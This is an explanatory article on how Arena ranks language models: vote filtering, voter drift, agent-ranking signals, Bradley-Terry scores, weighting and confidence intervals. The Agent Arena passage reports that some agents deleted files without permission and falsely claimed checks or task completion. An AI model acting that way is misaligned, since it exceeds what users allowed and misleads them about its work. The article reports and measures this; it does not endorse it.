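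The test is even weaker when two models are evenly matched. A vote on such a pair has a p-value of about 0.5 at the lowest, so it adds at most 1.4 to the total. The limit is always above 2 per vote, so no pattern of votes on these pairs can trigger the test. LMSYS also numbers the models, and under the paper's formula a vote for the lower-numbered model in a pair always has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to the total, however unpopular that model is.

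For a trial, LMSYS selected 25 visitors whose prompts were meaningless or repeated over and over, and 25 normal visitors with at least 50 votes each. With α at 0.1, the test caught 13 of the 25 bad visitors and flagged one of the 25 normal ones. The paper reports a true positive rate of about 90%, but this is the share of flagged visitors who were bad, 13 out of 14. The term usually means the share of bad visitors caught, which was 52%. LMSYS attributed the misses to many of these visitors behaving normally some of the time.

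The figure of 90% also depends on the trial having equal numbers of good and bad visitors. If only 20 of every 1,000 visitors were bad, a test with the same error rates would catch about ten of them and flag about 39 normal visitors, so four out of five flagged visitors would be normal. Losing their votes would do little harm if their tastes were ordinary, but the test flags people who disagree with the majority, and some of them may have good reasons, such as knowing more about the subject.

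On 17 September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Like LMSYS before it, Arena explained that some people's votes are arbitrary, but it did not publish the test it used or the number of votes removed. A few very active visitors can have a large effect, since the most active 1% of network addresses cast 22% of the votes in the battles that Chen and colleagues analysed. Organised groups of false voters are a separate problem, because they can behave normally on most pairs.

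### Voters become harder to please

Even an honest, careful voter may judge the same answer differently a year later. Chen and colleagues studied this in 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between models that should not have changed in that time, because their weights were public or the developer offered them as fixed, dated versions. This left 106 models in 2,231 different pairs.

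For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in 2023 and at least 50 in the later part of the period. The share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Visitors' choices between the two answers were much steadier than their "both are bad" votes, whose share rose by about 14 points from January to August 2024. When visitors chose one of the answers, they picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time. That share showed no trend over the same months, and the margin of error allowed for a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction.

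The stronger model's share was not steady in the first months of the study. It fell by as much as 9 points in 2023, when the site had few votes and only a few early models. Even when the average is steady, individual pairs could be changing in opposite directions.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. A voter has a minimum standard and rejects both answers if neither reaches it. Otherwise, the voter picks the better one. If the standard rises, the voter rejects both answers more often but has no reason to change their mind about which is better.

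Suppose 100 visitors vote on a pair of models, with 60 choosing the stronger model, 30 the weaker one and 10 "both are bad". A year later, another 100 votes split 50, 25 and 25. If a site reported how often visitors accept each model's answers, both models would appear to have become worse. But the stronger model still wins two out of three decisive votes.

This strengthens the case for asking voters to choose between two answers rather than mark each out of ten. A model marked in a lenient year would keep an advantage over one that arrived later, while the two answers in a battle always face the same standard. Changing standards can still affect relative scores if "both are bad" votes enter the fit. Chen and colleagues count such a vote as half a win for each side in their own ratings. In the example, this would reduce the stronger model's lead from 108 points to 89, although neither model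 had changed.

The rise could have had other causes, such as harder prompts. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompt's language, difficulty and subject labels, and the increase was still 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 points a month in single-question conversations with easy English prompts. Since the log doesn't include the prompts themselves, changes that the labels miss may account for part of the rise.

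A model with fixed weights can still behave differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. Among models whose answers had kept a stable length, the share still rose, but more slowly, by 1.16 points a month. Changes to the website did not explain the rise either. The researchers found 56 revisions of the battle page in the software's public history, and the share also rose between revisions.

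Voters did seem to become harsher. Among people who voted over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes from the same network address rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Newcomers' first votes were also 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair of models for each month later that they arrived, perhaps because they had become used to better models elsewhere.

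Voters who had seen a strong model in their previous battle were no harsher in the next one, which suggests that standards rise slowly. The data can't show whether voters came to expect more or became better at noticing mistakes.

Visitors' standards rose almost as much as the models improved. The average model in August 2024 was strong enough to score about 78% against the average model from May 2023, yet the share of battles in which visitors rejected both answers rose slightly over that period, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

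Sites that want to know how often people find an answer acceptable can correct for such a shift by keeping some old models in the battles. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models. For each model, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted that from the model's own figures. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### What a voter cannot easily judge

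Consistent votes can still be wrong, because visitors have to know the subject or look it up to spot a false date or an invented quotation, and the expert check suggests that many do neither. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account. LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its method measured models' helpfulness but overlooked their safety.

The problem grows when the model is an agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools such as web search or a command line. The user may see only the finished website or spreadsheet and the agent's account of how it was made. In October 2026, Arena compared 27 models in 90,000 sessions with agents and found that even the most advanced ones sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never performed. A user who believes such a report may well be satisfied with the work. Most people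 also cannot be expected to read several hours of work from each of two agents and choose between them.

Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, therefore ranks agents without battles. A user gives a task to a single agent, and the site chooses at random which model runs it. Arena then looks for signs of success or failure in the record of the session. It started with these five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on the approve or disapprove button for a task was an approval.
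- **Praise and complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than explicit complaint.
- **Steerability:** whether the agent fixed a mistake to the user's satisfaction after the user pointed it out.
- **Bash recovery:** how many further commands the agent needed after one of its own commands had failed. Bash is a widely used command-line language.
- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that did not exist.

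For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average over all models and calls the difference net improvement. If users approve 70% of a model's tasks and the average over all models is 60%, its net improvement on that signal is 10 points. The overall score is the plain average across the signals. Because the site assigns models at random, each model should get a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, and of patient and impatient users. The comparison is less reliable in some sessions, since the site may switch to another model when a response seems likely to fail.

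Human judgment still plays a large part. Clicks on the approve button and messages of praise are also absolute verdicts, the kind that became harsher in Chen and colleagues' study. Random assignment should protect against much of this drift, because users judge models on the site in the same month by the same standards. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, which reduces the advantage of results from more lenient months. Users can still be misled, and those who leave without a click or a comment give no verdict. Signals from the command line avoid this problem, because a failed command produces an error whether or not the user notices it.

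Choosing the signals is also difficult. The original steerability score counted only what happened after a user had corrected the agent, so a model earned nothing for getting everything right and had more chances to score if it made mistakes. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every reply it could judge. The bash score had a similar flaw, since it measured recovery from errors and gave no credit for avoiding them. In October, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, and many models' ranks changed. Arena now uses a language model to judge which failures were the agent's fault, because fixed rules had counted some correct tests as errors and missed some real errors.

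Arena (2026) reports that by 18 November the overall score no longer included tool hallucination and gave equal weight to the other four signals in their current forms. Users do not learn which model they used even after giving feedback, so the blinding is stricter than in battles. A separate Alignment Index covers unauthorised actions, false claims about what the user said or did, and false claims that a task is complete.

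Agent Arena had recorded 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models by 13 August, ten weeks after its launch (Arena, 2026). Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers only programming tasks, included 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions on 22 November. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 1,487 points, 107 more than the next model. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the text ranking that month, was seventh with 1,291. Ranked only on task completion, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have been first, eight points ahead of Fable.

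## How do votes become a win matrix and a score?

To rank models, Arena uses only the names of the two models and the result from each battle that passes its filters. These results reflect an underlying win matrix, a table that gives, for each pair of models, the probability that voters prefer one to the other. A model's score condenses all its entries in the table into a single number.

Suppose a site has three models, A, B and C, and 100 votes on each pair, with no ties. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 75 times. The estimated win matrix gives the share of battles won by the model in each row:

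| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 55% |
| C | 25% | 30% | – | 27.5% |

The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half, so three models need three separate probabilities, while the 427 models on Arena's list would need more than 90,000. Arena fits its scores to the votes without first filling in the table, but the table makes it easier to see what a score leaves out.

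### Estimating the win matrix

If a site fixes the number of battles for each pair in advance, it can just count wins. But LMSYS let earlier votes influence which pairs came next, which can distort the count. Suppose A and B are equally good. A site shows them once, then shows them a second time whenever A lost, but only half the time if A won. A's share of wins will average 56.25%, because the site is more likely to stop when A is ahead.

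To correct for this, LMSYS divides each win by P, the probability that the site would choose that pair for that battle. If T is the total number of battles on the site, across all pairs, the estimate for A against B is:

estimated win probability = (1/T) × (sum of 1/P over all battles in which A beat B)

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions. If A's true win probability is θ, each of the T battles adds P × θ × (1/P) = θ to the sum on average. In the example, T is 2, and a second win in a row counts double because the site had only a 50% chance of showing the pair again. With this weighting, the estimate averages exactly 50%.

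An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. Suppose a site holds 1,000 battles and each has a 10% chance of being between A and B. The expected number of battles for that pair is 100, but by luck there are 110, and A wins 66 of them. A's actual share of wins is 60%, but the estimator gives 66% because it divides by the expected number of battles instead of the actual number. The method also requires P to be above zero, because a pair that is never shown has no wins to divide.

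### Why raw win rates mislead

Many entries in the win matrix are empty or nearly empty, but ranking models by their overall share of wins instead can mislead, because that share depends heavily on which opponents each model faced. Suppose the same three models have the same win rates as before, but A meets B 100 times and C only 20 times, while B meets C 900 times. A then wins 75 of its 120 battles, or 62.5%, and B wins 670 of its 1,000, or 67%. B has the higher share because 900 of its battles were against C, the weakest model, even though A beats B 60% of the time and does better than B against C.

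The problem disappears if every pair has the same number of decisive votes, because ranking by total wins then gives the same order as a Bradley-Terry fit. Equal numbers are less common than you might expect. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, a 2026 paper, considers models that all attempt the same questions. A question produces a winner between two models only if exactly one of them answers it correctly, so some pairs get many more decisive results than others. As the number of questions grows, average accuracy and Bradley-Terry scores each converge, but they may rank the models differently.

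### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model takes the strength of opponents into account by estimating all the strengths together. According to Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, it dates from the 1950s and builds on work by Ernst Zermelo from the 1920s. If A has strength s_A and B has strength s_B, the model assumes that:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

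Here e is the constant 2.718. Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that leads by one unit has about a 73% chance. A lead of d units gives odds (the ratio of wins to losses) of e^d to 1, so odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C, then A must have odds of 6 to 1 against C. This method can therefore rank A and C even if they have never met.

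To find the strengths, the fit looks for the values that make the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For the three models, with p_AB as the predicted probability that A beats B, the probability of the votes is proportional to:

p_AB^60 × (1 − p_AB)^40 × p_BC^70 × (1 − p_BC)^30 × p_AC^75 × (1 − p_AC)^25

With millions of votes, this product becomes too small for a computer to store, so the software adds up the logarithms of its factors instead. If y is 1 when the first model wins and 0 when it loses, and p is the predicted chance of a win, each vote adds −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] to a total called the loss. The best strengths are those with the lowest loss.

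This is an ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no results from columns of numbers. Each model has a column, and each battle has a row with +1 for one competitor, −1 for the other, and 0 for everyone else. Here are the rows for the example, with identical ones combined:

| Battle | Column A | Column B | Column C | y = 1 | y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | −1 | 0 | 60 votes | 40 votes |
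| B against C | 0 | +1 | −1 | 70 votes | 30 votes |
| A against C | +1 | 0 | −1 | 75 votes | 25 votes |

Multiplying each number in the first row by the corresponding model's strength and adding the results gives s_A − s_B, the difference used in the formula. Arena says it uses Bradley-Terry partly because other columns, such as columns for style, are easy to add.

### Solving the example

At the lowest loss, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 60 battles against B and 75 against C, for a total of 135. B won 40 + 70 = 110, and C won 30 + 25 = 55. The fitted probabilities must therefore satisfy:

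- **For A:** 100 × p_AB + 100 × p_AC = 135
- **For B:** 100 × (1 − p_AB) + 100 × p_BC = 110

C's equation follows from these two because the three totals must add up to 300. A computer solves the equations by trial and improvement. If it starts with equal strengths, it predicts 100 wins for each model. That is 35 too few for A, 10 too few for B and 45 too many for C, so it raises A, raises B a little and lowers C, and repeats this until the totals match. The result is:

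| Pair | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate | Gap in strength | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 58.9% | 0.361 | 63 |
| B over C | 70% | 68.9% | 0.796 | 138 |
| A over C | 75% | 76.1% | 1.157 | 201 |

The last column gives the strengths on the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Those odds correspond to a lead of ln 10, or about 2.303, units of strength, so one unit equals 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7 points. A's lead of 0.361 units over B becomes 0.361 × 173.7 ≈ 63 points.

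An Arena post on extensions of the method describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and calls it "purely cosmetic". Taken literally, this conversion would turn A's lead into 144 points under the natural-log formula in the same post. The post omits a step found in LMSYS's original code, which has a copy on Hugging Face. The code's columns contain +ln 10 and −ln 10 instead of +1 and −1, which divides the fitted strengths by 2.303 before the code multiplies them by 400.

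The votes determine only the gaps between scores, so someone has to choose where to set the scale. If the average is set to 1000, A has 1088 points, B 1025 and C 887. The original code instead shifted all the scores equally so that Llama-13b, an early open model from Meta, had 800. If C were Llama-13b, B would have 938 points and A 1001.

### Why the fit misses all three win rates

Three models have three pairwise win rates but only two independent gaps in strength, since A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. A's odds against B were 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and B's odds against C were 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. Multiplying these gives A odds of 3.5 to 1 against C, a win rate of 77.8%. Voters preferred A to C only 75% of the time, so no set of strengths can match all three results.

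A's predicted wins must still total 135, so if the fit predicts one fewer win against B than A actually won, it must predict one more against C. Because each pair has the same number of votes, all three predictions miss by the same amount, about 1.1 percentage points.

Such a miss could easily be due to chance, because each win rate based on 100 votes has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. The miss also adds very little to the loss, which falls from 207.9 with equal strengths to 184.7 at the best fit. Matching all three win rates exactly would lower it only to 184.6. If the same rates held over a million votes per pair, chance would no longer plausibly explain the miss, and Bradley-Terry would be slightly wrong about these models.

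The fit can also be badly wrong without any sign of this in the scores. Suppose A beats B in 90 of 100 battles, B beats C in all 100, and C beats A in 55. A again has 135 wins, B 110 and C 55, so the fit produces the same scores as before. It puts A 201 points above C and predicts that A will win 76% of their battles, although most voters preferred C. Real models are unlikely to form such an extreme circle, but a reader can detect even a mild one only by comparing the predictions with the win matrix.

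The fit depends only on each model's total wins and the number of battles between each pair, so identical rows can be combined, as in the table above, to save computing. Clayton did this with about 1.7 million votes on 138 models, which left about 22,000 rows. Together with other improvements, this cut the time for 100 repetitions of the fit from 19 minutes to 8 seconds.

### From Elo to Bradley-Terry

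Elo, which produced Chatbot Arena's first scores, uses the same formula for expected win rates. After each battle, a model's new rating is its old rating plus K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the change. In the copy of the code on Hugging Face, K is 4 and every model starts at 1000, so the winner of a battle between two new models gains two points and the loser drops two.

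The final Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 and A wins 60 of their 100 battles. If A's wins come first, A ends up about 17 points behind B, because B's late wins count for more. If B's wins come first, A ends up about 109 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit gives A a lead of 70 points in either order. Votes on a real site arrive in a much more mixed order, but LMSYS still found the ratings too variable. It tried different values of K, then resorted to calculating the ratings for 1,000 random orders of the same votes.

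Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. It also lets a federation update two players' ratings without reprocessing every past game. In December 2023, LMSYS argued that neither advantage mattered for language models, because it had the complete record of battles and most models did not change, so an old vote was as informative as a new one. Bradley-Terry estimates the strengths that Elo is meant to track, but assumes they are fixed.

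Because of that assumption, LMSYS had to be stricter about what counted as one model. OpenAI had replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with a June version, and the site had pooled the votes on both. Once LMSYS separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the March version would win 57% of the time. The newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only six points higher than the older one.

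Voters may have preferred the older GPT-4, but the visitors or their prompts might also have changed over the summer, and the March version had not been compared with models added after its removal. To find out, LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. Even a version labeled with a date can change while in use, and a Bradley-Terry fit would then give a single average strength for two different models.

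### Giving rare pairs more weight

In a plain fit, every battle counts equally, so a pair with 10,000 battles influences the scores far more than a pair with 100. To estimate the scores the site would have found if it had shown all pairs equally often, the LMSYS paper applies inverse weighting here too. It multiplies each battle's loss by 1/P, where P is the pair's chance of being chosen, so a battle on a pair with a 1% chance counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 10% chance.

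These weights make little difference if Bradley-Terry describes the voters correctly and there are plenty of votes. In that case, any mix of pairs that connects all the models leads to the same strengths. The weights matter when the model is only approximately right. Suppose voters prefer A to B 52% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 70%. The odds for A over B and B over C would imply that A beats C nearly 72% of the time, so C does unusually well against A. The scores for A and B then depend on how often each pair appears:

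| Battles on A–B, A–C and B–C | Weighting | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | None | B, by 14 points |
| 1,000, 100, 100 | None | A, by 10 points |
| 1,000, 100, 100 | Inverse | B, by 14 points |

When the site mostly shows A against B, A leads because the fit stays close to their direct results, which A narrowly wins. When all pairs count equally, B leads because its better record against C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Multiplying every pair's battle count by a million would not change either lead, because the disagreement between the two rankings does not come from chance.

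It is unclear how long Arena has used such weights. The LMSYS paper included them in its formula in March 2024, but the code on Hugging Face counts every battle once. Later that month, a user pointed out that LMSYS's public script did not reproduce the published scores. Replying in eduagarcia's *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, LMSYS confirmed that it had used the same data and settings as the script. Unless the script had changed by then, the published ranking was unweighted.

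On 23 July 2025, Arena announced an improved scheme that weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. It explained that new models have few votes and that retired ones can't collect any more. If frequency is measured per pair, as in the LMSYS formula, this amounts to replacing the planned probability P with the pair's actual share of battles. In the earlier example with 110 battles and 66 wins, the pair would enter the fit with a win rate of 60%, not 66%.

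The drawback is that a few votes can have a large influence. If one pair has 5 battles and another has 5,000, each vote on the rare pair counts as much as a thousand votes on the common one. Arena reported wider confidence intervals after the change, but gave no figures for how much the scores moved.

Moondra and colleagues also weighted the votes this way for their rankings by language and task, and Scale AI's *Methodology* describes a weighted fit for some of the company's rankings. Scale AI adds that the weights are not strictly necessary when a site shows its pairs almost equally often.

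### Whether the scores are unbiased

*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy page, claims that with this weighting, "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased." Taken literally, this is false, but a more limited version is true.

The one-line proof above applies to the entries of the win matrix, but not to Bradley-Terry scores, which are not simple averages of votes. Even with perfect weights, the scores only approach their target as votes accumulate, and with few votes they can be far off in a predictable direction. For example, if a new model wins its first ten battles, a plain fit gives it an infinite score, because every increase in its strength makes ten straight wins more probable. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, so this is a minor problem for the overall ranking.

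Missing pairs are a more serious problem, because no weight can make up for battles that never took place. Arena requires at least one publicly available model in every battle, so two unreleased models are never compared directly. Models that were never on the site at the same time aren't either, and comparing them through a chain of shared opponents relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that odds multiply along the chain. If that assumption is slightly wrong, errors can build up over a long chain, and there are no direct votes between the two models to reveal them.

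A valid weighted fit requires stricter conditions than Arena's sentence suggests. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, analysed a site that chooses pairs based on earlier votes. Their guarantees require that every pair has a fixed minimum chance of appearing in every round and that the selection rule stabilizes over time.

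Each pair must keep appearing regularly for its estimated win rate to improve at the usual speed, where four times as many votes cut the error in half. Sargent and colleagues proved that if a pair's chance of appearing shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved method can reach this speed as the site's total votes grow, though estimates may still approach the right answer more slowly. Their method fills some gaps with predictions from a language model acting as judge, but as long as human votes are noisy, even a good judge does not remove the need to keep showing every pair.

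If all these conditions hold, the scores are correct only for a particular target. When Bradley-Terry is an approximation, there are no true strengths to recover, so "unbiased" has to mean unbiased for some definition of the best fit. Sargent and colleagues define the target as the Bradley-Terry scores that fit best when every pair has equal weight. They point out that a plain fit has a different target, which changes whenever the site changes how it chooses pairs. The ranking can therefore change even with unlimited votes and unchanged preferences.

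Other targets are also reasonable. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, another 2026 paper, takes the logarithm of the odds for every pair and finds the strengths whose gaps have the smallest sum of squared differences from these values. In the example where C does unusually well against A, this puts B ahead by 16 points instead of 14. A site could also give the most weight to battles between leading models, since people are choosing between those models.

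Weighting every pair equally gives most of the influence to models that few people would consider using. On a list of 427, a model in the top 20 has 19 opponents from the top 20 and 407 from below it. If voters had compared every pair, about 96% of the weight behind that model's score would come from battles with models below the top 20. This does little harm where Bradley-Terry fits well, but where it fits poorly, a model that is unusually good at beating weak opponents can rank above a model that voters prefer to it.

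The ranking also depends on which models are on the site. With only A and B, A would lead because 52% of voters prefer it. Once C is added and all three pairs count equally, B takes the lead, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Inverse weighting corrects for how often the site shows each pair, but not for which models it includes.

### Reproducing the calculation

Anyone can try these alternatives with Arena-Rank, the software that calculates Arena's scores. The company released it as an open-source Python package in December 2025. According to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the package replaced LMSYS's older public code, which nobody had maintained since the project became a company. It includes the newer weighting and a direct formula for confidence intervals, and it runs more than 30 times as fast as the old code.

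The input is a table with columns for the first model, the second model and the winner. A short example from LMArena downloads the 140,000 conversations released in July 2025, fits a basic Bradley-Terry model and prints the ten highest scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash tenth with 1061. This 63-point gap is the same as A's lead over B in the three-model example, so Gemini 2.5 Pro should win about 58.9% of its battles against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

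These scores differ from those in Arena's published rankings, and the choice of starting point explains only part of the difference. OpenAI's o3 is 45 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in this example, but was only 9 points behind in the ranking that gave eight occupations equal weight. The two calculations weighted subjects differently and may also have used different votes and style corrections. Reproducing a particular ranking therefore requires its exact settings as well as the software.

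Outsiders also need the votes, which are harder to get. Arena releases only a fraction of the data it collects, although it says anyone can audit its leaderboard using public data. The 140,000 conversations are equivalent to about 1.5% of the votes behind the November 2026 text ranking. The package also leaves out the steps that filter the votes beforehand, because LMArena deliberately separated them from the calculation. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic and test other weights on old votes, but they can't recalculate the current ranking.

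Two computers may give slightly different scores even with identical votes and settings, which is how LMSYS explained the mismatch that the user found in March 2024. The software adjusts the strengths step by step until they are close enough, and the two runs had stopped at different points. In LMSYS's own run on 511,252 battles, Claude 3 Opus led a version of GPT-4 by only about three points, so even small numerical errors could matter at the top of the list.

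## How certain is a model's rank?

Rounding differences between computers make a model's rank slightly uncertain, but random variation in who voted on which comparisons matters much more. Confidence intervals measure the uncertainty from this variation, though an interval for a score does not translate directly into an interval for a rank.

### Two ways to calculate an interval

Until July 2025, Arena used the bootstrap, a method that simulates collecting the votes again. The computer draws votes at random from the real ones until the sample is as large as the original set. It can draw the same vote more than once, so some votes appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It then fits new scores to this sample and repeats the process, for example 100 times. The spread of a model's scores across the samples gives its interval.

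Suppose model A beat model B in 60 of 100 battles, which puts A 70 points ahead. Most bootstrap samples would give A between 50 and 70 wins, or a lead of 0 to about 147 points, so 100 votes are barely enough to show that A is better.

The other method calculates the interval from a formula, using two totals. As before, p is the fitted chance that the first model wins, and y is the result, 1 or 0. The first total adds up p(1 − p), which measures how sharply the fit worsens when the scores move away from their best values. The second adds up (y − p)², which measures how far the actual votes scatter around the predictions. For a single gap between two models, the variance is:

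variance = (sum of (y − p)²) / (sum of p(1 − p))²

In the example, both totals are 24, so the variance is 1/24. Its square root, called the standard error, is the typical size of the chance error. In this case it is 0.204 units of strength, or about 35 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so A's lead is 70 ± 70 points.

With many models, the two totals become tables, and the formula places the second table, the scatter, between two copies of the inverse of the first, which is why statisticians call it the sandwich estimator. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the two totals are about equal and a simpler formula is enough. They differ when the model is wrong, as in the earlier example of three models that beat each other in a circle. The fit gave A a 76% chance against C, but A won only 45 of their 100 battles. For those battles, p(1 − p)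 is 0.18 per vote, while the actual scatter is 0.34. The simpler formula would use 0.18 and understate the noise.

With enough votes, the sandwich interval is valid even when the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation. But it describes the best-fitting score, so it can't show that model A usually loses to model C.

LMSYS compared sandwich and bootstrap intervals in 2024 by replaying 213,576 old votes. The sandwich intervals were wider when there were few votes and slightly narrower when there were many. In a separate simulation, the researchers chose true scores, generated votes from them, and checked how often the intervals contained those scores. The share was close to its target regardless of how many models they included. But the simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the simulation did not test votes that depart from the formula, which sandwich intervals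 were designed to handle.

LMSYS wrote that it had chosen the sandwich estimator for its confidence intervals, but the site kept using the bootstrap until 23 July 2025. Arena switched then because repeatedly refitting the ranking model to millions of votes took too much computation. It reported that the two methods gave nearly the same intervals on its data.

As a rule of thumb, the formula gives an interval of roughly ±681/√n points for a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores are already well known. That is ±22 points at 1,000 votes, and quadrupling the votes halves the interval. For the two leading models in late November 2026, the rule gives ±10 for Gemini 4 Carbon and ±4 for Gemini 4 Argon, while the published figures were ±10 and ±5. Ties make actual intervals narrower, and uncertainty about the opponents' scores makes them wider.

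In their usual form, both methods treat votes as independent. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that real votes often are not, because the same person may judge many battles. If the most active voters share unusual tastes, the intervals understate the uncertainty. A bootstrap that resamples visitors, each with all their votes, instead of single votes would account for this.

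### Why reweighting produced more ties

On the day it changed the formula, Arena also began to give more weight to votes on rare pairs, and the intervals grew. Doubling a vote's weight doubles its effect on the score but quadruples its contribution to the variance.

Suppose a model has 900 votes against one opponent and 100 against another, and the site gives the two pairs equal weight. Each vote on the rare pair then counts nine times as much as a vote on the common one. If the opponents are about equally strong, the 1,000 votes are only as informative as 360 equally weighted ones, so the interval is two thirds wider than it would be if every vote counted equally.

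At the time, Arena calculated a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Models with overlapping intervals often shared a rank, so wider intervals produced more ties. Arena expected this especially in its vision ranking, where models had fewer votes.

### Raw rank and rank spread

In November 2025, Arena replaced the shared ranks with two separate figures. The raw rank is a model's position when all models are sorted by score, without ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions that the intervals allow:

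- **Best rank:** one plus the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end.
- **Worst rank:** one plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

A model's best rank is the rank it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is the rank it would have in the reverse case.

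LMArena listed ten models with their intervals when it released its ranking software. The spreads below count only these ten, so some could be wider if models further down the full list were included.

| Raw rank | Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124.07 | 1117.61 to 1130.53 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1097.88 | 1082.00 to 1113.77 | 2 to 6 |
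| 3 | Grok 4 | 1093.34 | 1078.44 to 1108.25 | 2 to 8 |
| 4 | o3 | 1079.39 | 1072.86 to 1085.92 | 2 to 9 |
| 5 | ChatGPT-4o, March version | 1078.14 | 1071.33 to 1084.94 | 2 to 9 |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1074.80 | 1064.55 to 1085.05 | 2 to 10 |
| 7 | DeepSeek R1, May version | 1074.48 | 1067.19 to 1081.78 | 3 to 10 |
| 8 | Grok 3 preview | 1071.28 | 1063.70 to 1078.85 | 3 to 10 |
| 9 | Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1067.21 | 1059.38 to 1075.04 | 4 to 10 |
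| 10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061.26 | 1055.31 to 1067.22 | 6 to 10 |

The March preview, listed as gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, has an interval from 1082 to 1113.77. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower end above 1113.77, so the March preview's best rank is second. Five other models have upper ends above 1082 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o3, ChatGPT-4o and the May preview), so its worst rank is sixth. DeepSeek R1's upper end is 0.22 points too low to count as a sixth, and a slightly wider interval would have made the spread 2 to 7.

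The old rule would have put five of these models in joint second place, including the May preview. DeepSeek R1, which scored only 0.32 points less than the May preview, would have been third because its interval was narrower. The rule favoured models with few votes because their intervals are wider and so less likely to fall entirely below another model's. Sorting by score removes that advantage from the rank column.

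Arena's announcement also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule can count models as tied even when their score intervals don't overlap. For example, the rank spreads of the March preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash both include sixth place, yet almost 15 points separate their score intervals. Comparing the intervals is a better way to tell two particular models apart.

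### Why all the intervals must hold at once

A model's rank depends on every other model's score. The March preview's rank is guaranteed to be between 2 and 6 only if all ten intervals contain the true scores. Each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true score, but if their errors were independent, the chance that all ten do would be only about 60%. On a list of 427 models, about 21 intervals would miss the true score on average.

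Intervals are called simultaneous when there is a 95% probability that all of them contain their true values. They have to be wider than separate 95% intervals. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the intervals. For ten models, each interval then extends 2.81 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The March preview's interval becomes 1075 to 1121, and its rank spread grows from 2–6 to 1–9, nearly the whole table. For 427 models, the correction would roughly double the width of every interval.

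LMSYS's paper used a region based on the chi-squared distribution that contains all the scores at once. When this region is used to give each model a separate interval, the intervals are about four times as wide as ordinary ones with 50 models, and about eleven times as wide with 427. LMSYS acknowledged that ranks technically require such a correction but found it too cautious, so the paper shows the intervals both with and without it.

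Arena's current rank spreads do not include the correction. The variances LMArena published match ordinary intervals of 1.96 standard errors, and the new ranks did not change those intervals.

Requiring two intervals not to overlap is already a strict test, which makes the omission less serious. Two equally wide intervals separate only if the gap between the two scores reaches about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. Two equally good models would be that far apart by chance less than 0.6% of the time. If a model has nine close rivals, the chance of wrongly separating it from any of them is about 5%. If a reader picks one model in advance and it has only a few close rivals, its spread may therefore be fairly reliable.

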